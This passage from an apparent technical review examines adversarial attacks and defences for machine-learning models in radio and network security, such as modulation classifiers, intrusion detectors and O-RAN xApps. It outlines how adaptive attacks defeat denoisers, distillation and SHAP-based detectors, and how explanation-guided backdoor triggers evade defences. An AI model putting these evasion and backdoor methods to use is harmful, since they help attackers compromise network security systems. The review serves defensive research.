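Training normally pushes a classifier towards a probability of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Label smoothing uses less extreme targets, which discourages overconfidence. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) train a classifier on eleven modulation schemes, with a target of 0.909 for the correct scheme and 0.009 for each of the others. They also add Gaussian noise to the training signals.

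They combine this with a way to reject suspicious inputs. The difference between an adversarial example and the original signal grows much more through the network's layers than random noise of the same power does. A second classifier uses the last layer's output to score each scheme, and the system rejects the signal if every score is below a threshold. They set the threshold to reject 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have classified correctly.

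Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues estimated the smallest change per input value that would fool the system. Adding label smoothing and noise to rejection raised the average from 0.00113 to 0.00167, so the attacker would need about 48% more amplitude, or 3.4 dB more power.

The accuracy results count a rejected adversarial example as a success. This makes sense in the paper's scenario, where a military receiver would otherwise waste effort trying to decode a signal with the wrong scheme. But a sender that wants to hide its modulation, like the one in Hameed and colleagues' experiments, succeeds whether the receiver mislabels the signal or rejects it.

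### Cleaning the input

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the model sees the input. Liu and colleagues train a transformer to recover a clean signal x from a mixture with random noise ε:

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the clean signal. In use, the receiver gives the network the received signal and a fixed value of t, as if the perturbation were the remaining noise. A lower t makes the network change the signal more. The network makes one pass and sends its estimate of the clean signal to the ordinary classifier. The following accuracies show the trade-off:

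| Value of t | Clean signals | Weakest PGD | Strongest PGD | Carlini-Wagner, 9 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 61.3% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 70.7% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise. They report that the denoiser is at least 20.58% more accurate under PGD than adversarial training in relative terms, which is a lead of at least six or seven percentage points. The lead is larger under Carlini-Wagner, where accuracy is 61% with the denoiser and 32% with adversarial training, perhaps because the perturbation is so small that a slight correction can undo it.

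For a model that sets transmit power, a denoising autoencoder can learn to recover the true user positions from altered ones. This should be harder than cleaning a modulated radio signal, which follows a pattern. Users can be almost anywhere in a cell, so a position shifted by half a metre is as plausible as the true one. The autoencoder could still learn to reverse a particular attack, because the power model's gradient determines the direction of the shift. Its effectiveness would then depend on the attacks in its training data, as it does for adversarial training. Manoj and colleagues' combination of adversarial training and rescaling is a useful benchmark for any such denoiser.

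### Distillation and ensembles

Defensive distillation trains one network on the probabilities that another produces. Both networks divide their raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A high T makes the probabilities less extreme, so the second network learns from softer labels. After training, the engineer sets T back to 1.

This last step pushes the network's output probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at T = 50. The difference between its two raw scores is then 50 × ln 9 ≈ 110. At T = 1, the probability of the wrong class is e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so FGSM produces no perturbation.

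The class boundary hasn't moved, though. An attacker can get a useful gradient by dividing the scores by 50 again, or by using the difference between the scores instead of the loss. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation this way in 2017. The 2022 study that uses defensive distillation to protect millimetre-wave beam prediction considers four gradient attacks, but resisting standard versions of such attacks would be weak evidence of robustness.

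An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so the attacker has to mislead most of them. If a perturbation fools each of three models on 20% of signals, and their errors are independent, it fools a majority on only 10.4%. If the models fail on the same signals, the ensemble is no better than one model. Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on the same data, so real ensembles are probably closer to the second case. An attacker who knows all the models can also attack the sum of their losses. Even random changes to traffic can evade a random forest, which is an ensemble of trees.

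### Why defences need adaptive attacks

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a misleading gradient makes an attack fail but the model remains just as vulnerable. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same problem in image classifiers for voting ballots that had no special defence. The classifiers were so confident that limited numerical precision reduced their gradients to zero. A modified loss function made the attack work.

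*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classification. One defence did well against attacks that computed gradients through it, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that computed gradients through a smoother approximation of it. Another defence, which produced more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy in the same tests. Adaptive attacks can therefore provide good evidence that a defence works, as well as that it fails.

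Liu and colleagues report no attack computed through their denoiser, and two details of their results suggest that they attacked the classifier alone. At t = 0.70, the system was slightly more accurate under weak PGD than on clean signals, although an attack on the whole system should not raise accuracy. At t = 0.85, AutoAttack, which includes improved versions of PGD, reduced accuracy less than PGD did at the same strength (to 46.7%, compared with 42.3% for PGD). The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker who had a copy could compute the gradient through both networks, which might make accuracy much lower.

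| Study | Defence | Was there an adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Denoiser | No attack reported through the denoiser |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | Filter and smoothing | None described, but the certificate covers every attack within its radius |
| Li | Smoothing for intrusion detection | No, only PGD transferred from a tree-based surrogate; the certificate covers changes to controllable features |
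| Kim and colleagues | Smoothing | None described |
| Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues | Label smoothing, noise and rejection | Yes, through the whole system, but with only one gradient step |
| *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* | Adversarial training and smoothing | A strong general attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts |
| Thompson and Suomalainen | Adversarial training of trees | A general attack, not one designed for the defence |

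The attack by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues is the clearest example of an adaptive test in the table, since it had to both produce a wrong label and exceed the rejection threshold. But it is a weak test because it takes only one step, and a multi-step attack such as PGD can succeed against defended classifiers where a one-step attack fails.

### Time, changing channels and retraining

An effective defence may take too long to run in a network. Chiejina and colleagues' jammer detector takes 44 milliseconds to classify a spectrogram, so classifying noisy copies one after another would take 0.88 seconds for 20 copies, 8.8 seconds for 200 and more than seven minutes for 10,000. The near-real-time controller's loops last at most a second. Parallel hardware would reduce these times but require more equipment and energy. Li uses 200 copies to certify each flow and concludes that this rules out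 real-time use.

A smaller model could help. Li also smoothed tree-based detectors, which need much less compute than a large language model, and certified between 37% and 80% of flows at a radius of 0.05 without training the detectors on noise. *RRISE* (2026) speeds up certification with a surrogate that estimates the radius, which is useful when a system certifies many inputs with the same model and noise. An estimated radius can be too large, so the operator would need to allow for the estimator's errors before treating it as a guarantee.

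Adversarial training and label smoothing don't slow the model down in use. A denoiser adds one more network to run, which is far less work than running the model on hundreds of noisy copies of each input.

Liu and colleagues needed 14.68 hours on one graphics card for adversarial training and 1.21 hours to train the denoiser. Adversarial training takes longer because it has to compute new attacks throughout. An operator who repeated it every day would keep that card busy for more than half the time.

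Radio models may need such updates because channels and interference change. Liu and colleagues used only signals with an SNR of 10 dB, so their denoiser might treat the effects of a different channel as a perturbation and remove useful detail. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* combines adversarial training before deployment with later adaptation to new conditions. Each update changes the model, so the operator would have to repeat the adaptive tests and recompute any certificates.

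## Using explanations to detect attacks and repair inputs

When a perturbation changes the label a model assigns, it may also change which features the label depends on. A second program could compare each new input's attributions with those of normal inputs and raise an alarm if they look unusual.

Suppose an intrusion detector outputs a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (attack), with an average of 0.5. It outputs 0.1 for two flows, but one of them is an intrusion that someone has disguised. Their attributions might be:

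| Feature | Harmless flow | Disguised intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Packets per second | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Duration | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Smallest packet | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Sum | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The detector classifies the intrusion as harmless only because of its smallest packet, which does not affect the score of the harmless flow. An operator who saw only the two scores could not tell the flows apart.

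Attributions come from the input and the model, so they cannot contain information missing from both. At best, they make the signs of an attack easier to find. If an attacker gives a flow the same features as harmless traffic, the flow's attributions will also be the same. Han and colleagues' attack on Kitsune searches for packets with such features, so it would be a demanding test of attribution-based defences. Most tests have instead used gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD.

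### SHAP signatures of attacked images

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) develops this idea for image classifiers. It starts from a theory that classifiers use both robust and non-robust features. A robust feature, such as the wheels of a car, changes only if the image changes a lot. A non-robust feature is a faint pattern that predicts the label well but changes under a small perturbation. Attacks mostly alter non-robust features, so Fidel and colleagues expected the labels of attacked images to depend on these features more than usual.

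Their method computes SHAP values for the neurons in the last layer before the output instead of for pixels. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 64 neurons in this layer. Each neuron gets one SHAP value per class, so each image has a signature of 640 numbers. A second network learns to distinguish the signatures of normal images from those of attacked ones.

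The AUROC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. To simulate an unfamiliar attack, Fidel and colleagues trained the detector without one combination of attack method and norm, then tested it on that combination. They repeated this for each combination, and the AUROCs were almost the same (0.965 and 0.973). But the training data could still include similar attacks, such as the same method with a different norm.

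It is unclear how much SHAP contributes to these results. Suppose the final layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, and SHAP explains these scores by replacing absent neurons with their averages. The SHAP value of neuron i for class j is then

$$\phi_{ij}=w_{ij}\,(a_i-\bar a_i)$$

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation, āᵢ its average and wᵢⱼ the weight. All 640 numbers follow from the 64 activations, so a detector could use the activations directly. Fidel and colleagues list an earlier detector that used activations and was 87% accurate on average, but it faced other attacks, and accuracy is not comparable with AUROC. They did not train their own detector on the activations, which would have been a fairer comparison.

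Fidel and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work and call them "not trivial", because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. This may be a minor obstacle, since the formula above has a simple derivative and an attacker could also use a smooth approximation. They also cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten earlier detection methods.

*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) tests a similar method on 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Simple classifiers that used the SHAP values detected the attacks with high accuracy. All the attacks had a budget of 0.1 and were versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is several times larger than is common in image research, so the attacks may have been unusually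 easy to detect.

### Fingerprints of network flows

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, apply the idea to a neural network that classifies flows as harmless or malicious. Their data come from a testbed with 105 connected devices. They compute the SHAP values of each flow's features and train an autoencoder to reproduce the values of unaltered flows. If z is the list of SHAP values for a new flow and A the autoencoder, the system raises an alarm when

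$$\lVert z-A(z)\rVert_2^2>\tau$$

The operator can set the threshold τ at the 95th or 99th percentile of the errors for unaltered flows. Unlike the detector for images, this one needs no attacked examples in training. Sharma and colleagues report that it detects FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks significantly better than an existing method.

However, the unaltered flows they use to train the autoencoder are all malicious. SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so a successful disguise always changes the sum. For the earlier detector with an average output of 0.5, an undisguised intrusion with an output of 0.9 has SHAP values that sum to 0.4. If a disguise lowers the output to 0.1, the sum becomes −0.4. An autoencoder trained on undisguised intrusions could detect this change alone, and nothing unusual about the reasons for the label.

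A harmless flow with an output of 0.1 also has a sum of −0.4, so it might well cause an alarm too. The second system has to tell harmless flows from disguised intrusions, because the intrusion detector labels both as harmless. A test in which all the unaltered flows are malicious would not measure whether it can.

The attacks also edit the features directly, so some altered flows may be impossible, and an operator could detect those with simple arithmetic. The attacker in this study knows everything about the intrusion detector but tries only to change the label it assigns. An adaptive attacker would also try to keep the autoencoder's error below τ.

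*From Opacity to Clarity*, by Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues, looks for signs of attacks in average SHAP values. Its neural network uses 22 traffic features to identify what users are doing, such as browsing the web. An FGSM attack reduced the network's accuracy from 96% to 71%. For web activity, the importance of the feature indicating UDP fell by about 16%, while that of the TCP feature almost doubled, making it the most important feature. The study used only 279 training samples and 103 test samples, so each test sample accounts for about one percentage point of accuracy.

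These averages come from a test set in which every sample was attacked. If only one input in 1,000 is attacked, and the importance of TCP doubles for that input, the average rises by 0.1%. An operator would not notice this change, and ordinary changes in traffic could cause much larger ones. Sandeepa and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends on how frequent the attacks are, and they propose an automatic detector as future work.

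They also tested poisoning. When they randomly changed half the training labels, the most important features changed clearly. Adding artificial samples that closely resembled the real data had little effect on accuracy, and the SHAP values stayed similar to those of the original model. They conclude that more damaging attacks are easier to see in the SHAP values, but an operator with a trusted test set could also see that damage as a loss of accuracy. A backdoor would be a more useful test because accuracy tests don't detect it, though average SHAP values for inputs without the trigger might not reveal it either.

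### Removing harmful samples from a radio signal

An explanation might also help to repair an attacked input. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, published in September 2025, presents a method called SHAP-AFT (SHAP-enhanced adversarial fine-tuning) that deletes the parts of a signal that mislead the classifier. The method works as follows:

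1. A detection network decides whether a signal has been attacked. Signals that it considers clean go to the original classifier.
2. The receiver collects 330 attacked signals whose modulation it knows and computes a SHAP value for each I and Q number. Each value measures how much the number raised or lowered the probability of the correct scheme.
3. It adds the values for I and Q at each of the 128 positions in the window and combines the results over all 330 signals.
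4. It selects the positions with the most negative totals and deletes them from every attacked signal.
5. It fine-tunes the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals with these positions removed, then uses the new classifier for the signals that the detection network has flagged.

The receiver needs the labels because they identify the correct scheme, whose SHAP values show whether a number helped or harmed the classification.

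A small example with two signals and four positions shows how the selection works:

| Position | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The receiver would delete position 2 first. Position 3 also has a negative average, but deleting it would remove useful information from signal 1. SHAP-AFT therefore deletes only the most harmful positions.

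The researchers tested SHAP-AFT on RML2016.10a. Compared with the undefended classifier, it raised accuracy at a budget of 0.1 by about 25 percentage points under FGSM, 51 under BIM and 34 under PGD. The gain under BIM was about 15 points at a budget of 0.025 and increased with the budget. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, SHAP-AFT was over 20 points more accurate than the other defences in the comparison.

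The budget limits the change to each input value, but the PGD and BIM attacks could not use all of it. PGD took ten steps of 0.001 from a random starting point at most 0.03 away, so it could change a value by at most 0.04. BIM took ten steps of 0.004 at the highest budget, so it could change a value by at most 0.07 even if it had the same random start. FGSM used the full budget of 0.1. The results therefore don't show how SHAP-AFT performs against a PGD attack that uses its whole budget.

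### What the deletion contributes

To separate the effects of deletion and fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned another classifier on attacked signals without deleting any positions. Averaged over four attacks, SHAP-AFT was significantly more accurate than this classifier, and the difference grew as the attacks got stronger. This is good evidence that deleting positions improves accuracy beyond fine-tuning alone.

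This result doesn't establish that SHAP is a good way to choose which positions to delete. Deleting any positions shortens the window, and Flowers and colleagues found that classifiers with shorter windows were more accurate under strong perturbations. Deletion also changes the spacing of the remaining samples, which could disrupt the precise pattern a perturbation depends on. The researchers don't report deleting the same number of positions at random, a test that would separate these effects from any benefit of SHAP.

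The choice of positions may not matter much. PGD computes a different perturbation for each signal, so the most harmful positions should vary, but SHAP-AFT deletes the same positions from every signal. Reducing the number of labelled signals from 330 to 40 hardly affected accuracy at budgets up to 0.075 and lowered it by about 9 points at 0.1. The harmful positions may be similar across signals, so that a small sample is enough to find them. Or it may make little difference which positions the receiver deletes, at least under weaker attacks.

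The researchers also show that more positions get negative SHAP values as PGD gets stronger. This follows partly from the definition of SHAP. Suppose the classifier's average probability for the correct scheme is 0.09 and it gives a clean signal a probability of 0.90. The SHAP values then sum to the difference, 0.81. If an attack reduces the probability to 0.05, the sum becomes −0.04, so at least one value must be negative.

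### Conditions for SHAP-AFT

The detection network is an ordinary neural network with convolutional, recurrent and attention layers. It uses the I/Q samples and no SHAP values, so its accuracy doesn't show that explanations can be used to detect attacks. It classifies about 97% of clean signals correctly and detects nearly all PGD attacks at medium and high budgets, but it detects Carlini-Wagner attacks less well.

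SHAP-AFT needs labelled signals that were perturbed by the same attack as the signals the receiver wants to classify. It assumes that a transmitter first sends known signals and that an attacker perturbs them on the way. But receivers often use modulation classifiers because the transmitter does not cooperate, as in surveillance, so nobody sends labelled signals. Even with a cooperative transmitter, an attacker could stay silent during the labelled signals or perturb them differently.

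The labelled and unlabelled test signals also had SNRs above 7 dB, which leaves out 14 of the 20 levels in RML2016.10a. At lower SNRs, noise alone causes many errors, and it may be harder to find the positions that an attack has made harmful.

The tests include no attack designed against SHAP-AFT. In the published algorithm, the receiver fine-tunes the classifier after the attacker has perturbed the signals, so the attacker never computes a perturbation against the fine-tuned classifier. Changing a model can by itself weaken an attack computed against the old version, as elShehaby and Matrawy's retraining experiment showed.

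An adaptive attacker could also try to mislead the detection network. Let q(x) be the probability that this network assigns to an attack, f the original classifier and L its loss. The attacker could solve

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\bigl(f(x+\delta),y\bigr)-\lambda\,q(x+\delta)$$

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Both networks are differentiable, so PGD can solve this directly. If the detection network mistakes the signal for a clean one, the receiver sends it to the original, undefended classifier, and the fine-tuning makes no difference.

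Both methods used attacks at a budget of 0.025 for training. Under PGD, adversarial training was competitive with SHAP-AFT at that budget, but SHAP-AFT did better at higher budgets. However, only SHAP-AFT had labelled signals from the current attack to show which positions to delete. A fairer comparison would give those signals to both methods.

### Cellular networks

A self-organising cellular network monitors its own performance and adjusts its settings automatically. Farooq, Usama and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial ML Attack on Self Organizing Cellular Networks*, attacked a neural network that detects sudden increases in dropped connections. They used 4,464 hourly records from two working 4G base stations, of which 524 were abnormal. With full knowledge of the model, they ran FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the few features that affect the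 output most. They report that the model's performance fell by more than 60%.

Only 12% of the records are abnormal. Missing all of them would reduce accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points, so the attacks must also have caused many false alarms. In a self-organising network, each false alarm could start an unnecessary adjustment.

Farooq and colleagues subtract the original records from the attacked ones and rank the features that changed. They call this an explanation, although it doesn't use attributions. FGSM changed 22 of 25 features, while JSMA changed six. Several of those six reflected faults in the network that connects base stations to the operator's core, the usual cause of dropped connections in these data. The ranking could help an operator decide which measurements to protect, but it can't detect an attack in progress because the operator would need the original record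 for comparison. Adversarial training, the defence they tested, worked better against FGSM than against JSMA.

### Explanations in O-RAN

*6G-XSec* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) and *XAInomaly* (Basaran and Dressler, 2025) build explanations into O-RAN controllers. None reports a test in which an attacker manipulates a model's input to mislead it.

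| Study | Type of explanation | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A language model describes suspicious messages | Five attacks on the mobile protocol |
| Fiandrino and colleagues | A graph links an agent's actions to their effects | Normal operation |
| Basaran and Dressler | SHAP values for unusual traffic | Anomaly detection and running time |

6G-XSec is the only one of these systems that was tested against attacks. Its xApp learns the normal sequence of control messages between phones and base stations and flags deviations. Its best model detected all five attacks, including one in which a phone keeps starting connections under new temporary identities without completing them, until the base station has no resources left for other phones. A large language model then describes what happened and suggests a response.

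These attacks exploit the mobile protocol and are not designed to look normal to the xApp. Some versions of the xApp use an autoencoder, the type of model that Han and colleagues evaded in Kitsune, so an attacker might be able to choose messages that the autoencoder reconstructs well. Wen and colleagues also assume that the controller is trustworthy, so they do not consider a malicious xApp that changes stored data. The language model bases its text on the suspicious messages, so it explains the attack but not why the detector raised an alarm.

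EXPLORA explains reinforcement-learning agents that divide spectrum and schedule transmissions. The agents' input is nine numbers that an autoencoder compresses from 90 measurements. These nine numbers have no obvious meaning to an engineer, so SHAP values for them would be hard to interpret. EXPLORA instead builds a graph in which each node is an action, with data on what happened to the network afterwards, and each edge is a change from one action to another. On Colosseum, Fiandrino and colleagues used the graph to replace actions that were likely to perform badly, which raised the median transmission rate by 4%.

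Such a graph might help expose a backdoor. The agent that Lacava and colleagues poisoned suddenly cut one slice's share when the trigger appeared, and a graph of its normal behavior might not contain that change. But the graph could also flag a legitimate response to a rare event, and a fixed minimum share for each slice would be simpler.

XAInomaly combines an autoencoder that detects unusual traffic with a faster way of computing SHAP values. Its training penalises the encoder for reacting strongly to small changes in the input. This might make the autoencoder harder to attack, although Basaran and Dressler introduced the penalty to reduce the influence of noise. The SHAP values show an operator which measurements made the traffic look unusual. They cannot help with an attack the autoencoder has missed unless the system also computes and checks them for traffic it classifies as normal.

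### False alarms

Most inputs in a working network are clean, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 of the 100,000 signals a receiver processes. SHAP-AFT's detection network passes about 97% of clean signals, so it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the other 99,900. Even if it detected every attack, only about one in 31 of its alarms would be true.

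The share of true alarms for other false-alarm rates, again with perfect detection, is:

| Clean inputs flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 3% | 2,997 | 3% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% |

Sharma and colleagues suggest thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles, which correspond to the rows for 5% and 1%. They also suggest a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, which would flag about 0.13% of clean flows if the errors were normally distributed. Reconstruction errors are sums of squares and often have a long tail of high values, so the actual rate could be much higher.

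The AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Fidel and colleagues also report that their detector reliably found most types of attack at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If one input in 1,000 were attacked, about 98% of the detector's alarms would be false at that rate.

The operator can reduce false alarms by looking at several inputs together, for example by raising an alarm only when the detection network flags at least four of ten signals. If the network flags each clean signal with a probability of 3%, and its errors are independent, ten clean signals will trigger an alarm only about 0.015% of the time. *Rogue Cell*'s detector for false reports benefited from a similar approach. But successive signals from one transmitter pass through similar channels, so errors will tend to occur together.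 An attacker who perturbs only an occasional signal would also stay below the threshold.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. SHAP-AFT sends the 2,997 clean signals it wrongly flags to the fine-tuned classifier, which may still label many of them correctly. False alarms would create much more work for a security team that had to investigate each one.

### Explaining a model in time

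Detectors like those of Fidel and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues need SHAP values for every input they check. Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, measured the cost of explanations for a small network that predicts a phone's data rate from five measurements. They ran it on a powerful graphics card. An attention layer, which gives different weights to different moments in the input, provides one of the explanations:

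| Explanation | Time to explain | Total time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 ms |
| Attention weights | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Attention and integrated gradients, 5 steps | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms |
| SHAP, 16 samples | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms |

Only the SHAP method would exceed the 10 milliseconds of the near-real-time controller's fastest loops, and its time is an estimate from a test outside the live network. With only 16 samples, the SHAP values also varied between runs, which would make an unusual explanation harder to recognise. At the same speed, 1,000 samples would take almost a second. Basaran and Dressler report that the faster SHAP method in XAInomaly runs 34% faster than its competitors, but reducing the time by that much would still mean about 10 milliseconds for 16 samples.

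SHAP-AFT avoids this delay for individual signals because it computes SHAP values only for the labelled ones. However, the receiver has no classifier adapted to a new attack until it has collected labelled signals, computed their SHAP values and fine-tuned the classifier for up to 60 passes through the training data.

In the XAI-on-RAN design, the explaining xApp can fetch the predictor's data from the controller's shared database. If the explaining xApp and the predictor read the measurements separately, a malicious xApp with write permission could change them just before the predictor reads them and restore them afterwards. The explanation would then describe a clean input that the predictor never used. To prevent this, the predictor could save the exact numbers it used in a record that other xApps cannot change.

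## How attackers use explanations

Attributions identify the inputs that most influence a model's output, which helps an attacker decide which ones to change. In the earlier Shapley example, a detector gave a flow a suspicion score of 0.9, of which 0.4 came from a short interval between packets and 0.3 from an unusual packet size. An intruder who can disguise only one of these should choose the interval, because that lowers the score to 0.4, while disguising the packet size lowers it only to 0.5.

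### What a ranking adds to a gradient

An attacker who has the model can compute both its gradient and any attribution, so a published explanation adds nothing for this attacker. But gradients and attributions can rank features differently. In a linear model, a feature's gradient is its weight, while its SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. Suppose feature A has a weight of 0.2 and is 1 unit above its average, while feature B has a weight of 0.1 and is 4 units above. The gradient ranks A first (0.2 against 0.1), and SHAP ranks B first (0.4 against 0.2). An attacker who can change one feature by one unit therefore has more effect on the output by changing A, while one who can return a feature to its average has more effect by choosing B.

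Neither ranking accounts for what the attacker can change. A detector may rely heavily on the destination address, which an intruder must leave unchanged.

Explanations help most when the attacker has no useful gradient. A decision tree, for example, doesn't provide one, but SHAP replaces whole feature values, which can cross the tree's thresholds. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to choose the trigger before the victim trains the model, so that model's gradient isn't available yet. An attacker who can read an operator's explanations but not its model may be able to work out part of the gradient from the explanations.

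### Where to put a trigger in a radio signal

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, use SHAP to choose which part of a signal will carry a trigger. They divide each simulated symbol, a transmitted block of 640 samples, into 10 or 20 windows. To score a window, they replace it with windows from other signals and measure how much the classifier's probability for the attacker's target modulation scheme changes. They repeat this with 100 random combinations of the other windows, average over 200 symbols per class, and select the window with the highest average.

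The trigger imitates the target scheme in that window:

$$t=\alpha\,\frac{\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)p}{\lVert\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)p\rVert_2}$$

Here μ is the median of the target scheme's samples in the window, p is the direction in which those samples vary most, λ sets the mix, and α sets the strength. The attacker adds t to some training symbols before transmission and changes their labels to the target scheme. This requires access to both the transmitter and the labels.

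Salmi and Bogucka compared the attack with two earlier ones against a convolutional classifier. The table gives the share of triggered signals that the classifier assigned to the target scheme:

| SNR | Attack at random locations | Input-agnostic attack | SHAP-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

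The SHAP-guided attack beats its rivals by a wide margin in heavy noise, but at 16 dB it does not beat the better of them. Salmi and Bogucka argue that this is because it targets the most vulnerable part of the signal, which still matters when noise covers the rest.

The result at −16 dB is hard to accept as evidence that the trigger works. The noise has 40 times the signal's power, and the trigger is at least 15 dB weaker than the signal, so the noise has more than a thousand times the trigger's power. Even a receiver with an exact copy of the trigger that combined all 64 samples of a long window would face noise about 20 times as strong as the trigger, although repeating the trigger in many symbols would help. Classifiers also classify few signals correctly at this SNR and may give most of them the same label. If that is the target label, the attack would appear to succeed even if the trigger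 had no effect. The paper does not report how often the backdoored classifier gives the target label to signals without the trigger at the same SNR, which would help test this.

The results also don't separate the effect of the choice of window from that of the choice of values. Separating them would require a test with the same trigger in a randomly chosen window. Salmi and Bogucka used a "poisoning ratio" of about 4% for all three attacks, but this is a share of the samples in a signal. They don't report what share of the training symbols they poisoned.

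They also tested three defences. Activation clustering compares the model's internal activations to find a separate group of training examples within a class. It detected 8.15% of the SHAP-guided attack, compared with 29.3% of the attack at random locations and 72.2% of the input-agnostic one. Neural Cleanse searches for a label that unusually small input changes can produce. It gave the SHAP-guided attack an anomaly score of at most 1.13, below the usual alarm threshold of 2. STRIP mixes a suspicious input with others and checks whether the model's output stays unusually certain, but it hardly separated triggered signals from clean ones. The attack at random locations also evaded Neural Cleanse and largely evaded STRIP, so an attacker doesn't need SHAP to get past those two.

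### Whose model the attacker explains

Salmi and Bogucka call this a black-box attack. They assume that the attacker has only the training data and knows nothing about the classifier's parameters, gradients or architecture. But SHAP values always describe a particular model. Salmi and Bogucka's formula computes these values from f_θ, their symbol for the target classifier, and they name no surrogate, so the attack as published uses explanations of the target model.

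SHAP needs only a model's outputs, so the attacker could in principle get these values by querying the target. With 20 windows, 100 combinations, two outputs for each and 200 symbols, that would take 800,000 queries for the target class alone. An outsider could hardly make that many without being noticed, and the stated assumptions don't allow queries anyway. Since the attacker has the training data, they could instead train a surrogate model and explain that. This would probably work, but the experiment doesn't establish how well.

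The attack succeeded about equally often against a convolutional, a recurrent and a fully connected classifier, which Salmi and Bogucka take as evidence that it transfers to black-box models. They don't say which of the three they used to choose the window. Each classifier was trained on the poisoned data, so each could learn the trigger directly. This makes transfer much easier than in an evasion attack, where the target model has not been trained on the perturbation.

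### Backdoors in radio fingerprinting

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses a surrogate model. The attacker can alter a tenth of a fingerprinting model's training data, and trains a small convolutional network on that tenth as the surrogate. The attacker then applies LIME to the surrogate, switching off blocks of 32 signal samples to find the block that contributes most to recognising the target device. Zhao and colleagues expect this block to matter to other models too, because a fingerprint comes from a device's hardware, not from the model.

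The trigger's values come from an autoencoder trained on the same data. The attacker averages the autoencoder's compressed representations of the target device's signals and inserts the part of that average that corresponds to the chosen block.

Unlike Salmi and Bogucka, Zhao and colleagues tested triggers that help to separate placement from values. The results below are for a convolutional network that identifies 130 Wi-Fi devices. The last column gives the success rate after a defender has removed half the neurons, choosing those that clean signals seldom activate, and retrained the network at a high learning rate:

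| Trigger | Success rate | Poisoned signals flagged as outliers | Success after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large values in the first 8 samples | 97.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Random noise, placed without LIME | 93.1% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| Random noise in the block LIME chose | 97.4% | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Autoencoder values in the block LIME chose | 97.8% | 1.0% | 70.7% |

A crude trigger at the start of the signal works just as often as one placed using LIME. LIME seems to give the attacker a backdoor that is harder to notice and remove. Noise in the block LIME selected survived the defence better than the crude trigger in all 16 combinations of model and Wi-Fi data. The full method did better still, with success rates of 8% to 71% after the defence. However, the triggers differ in length and strength as well as position, and none of the four puts the same values in a random block, so LIME may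 account for only part of the improvement.

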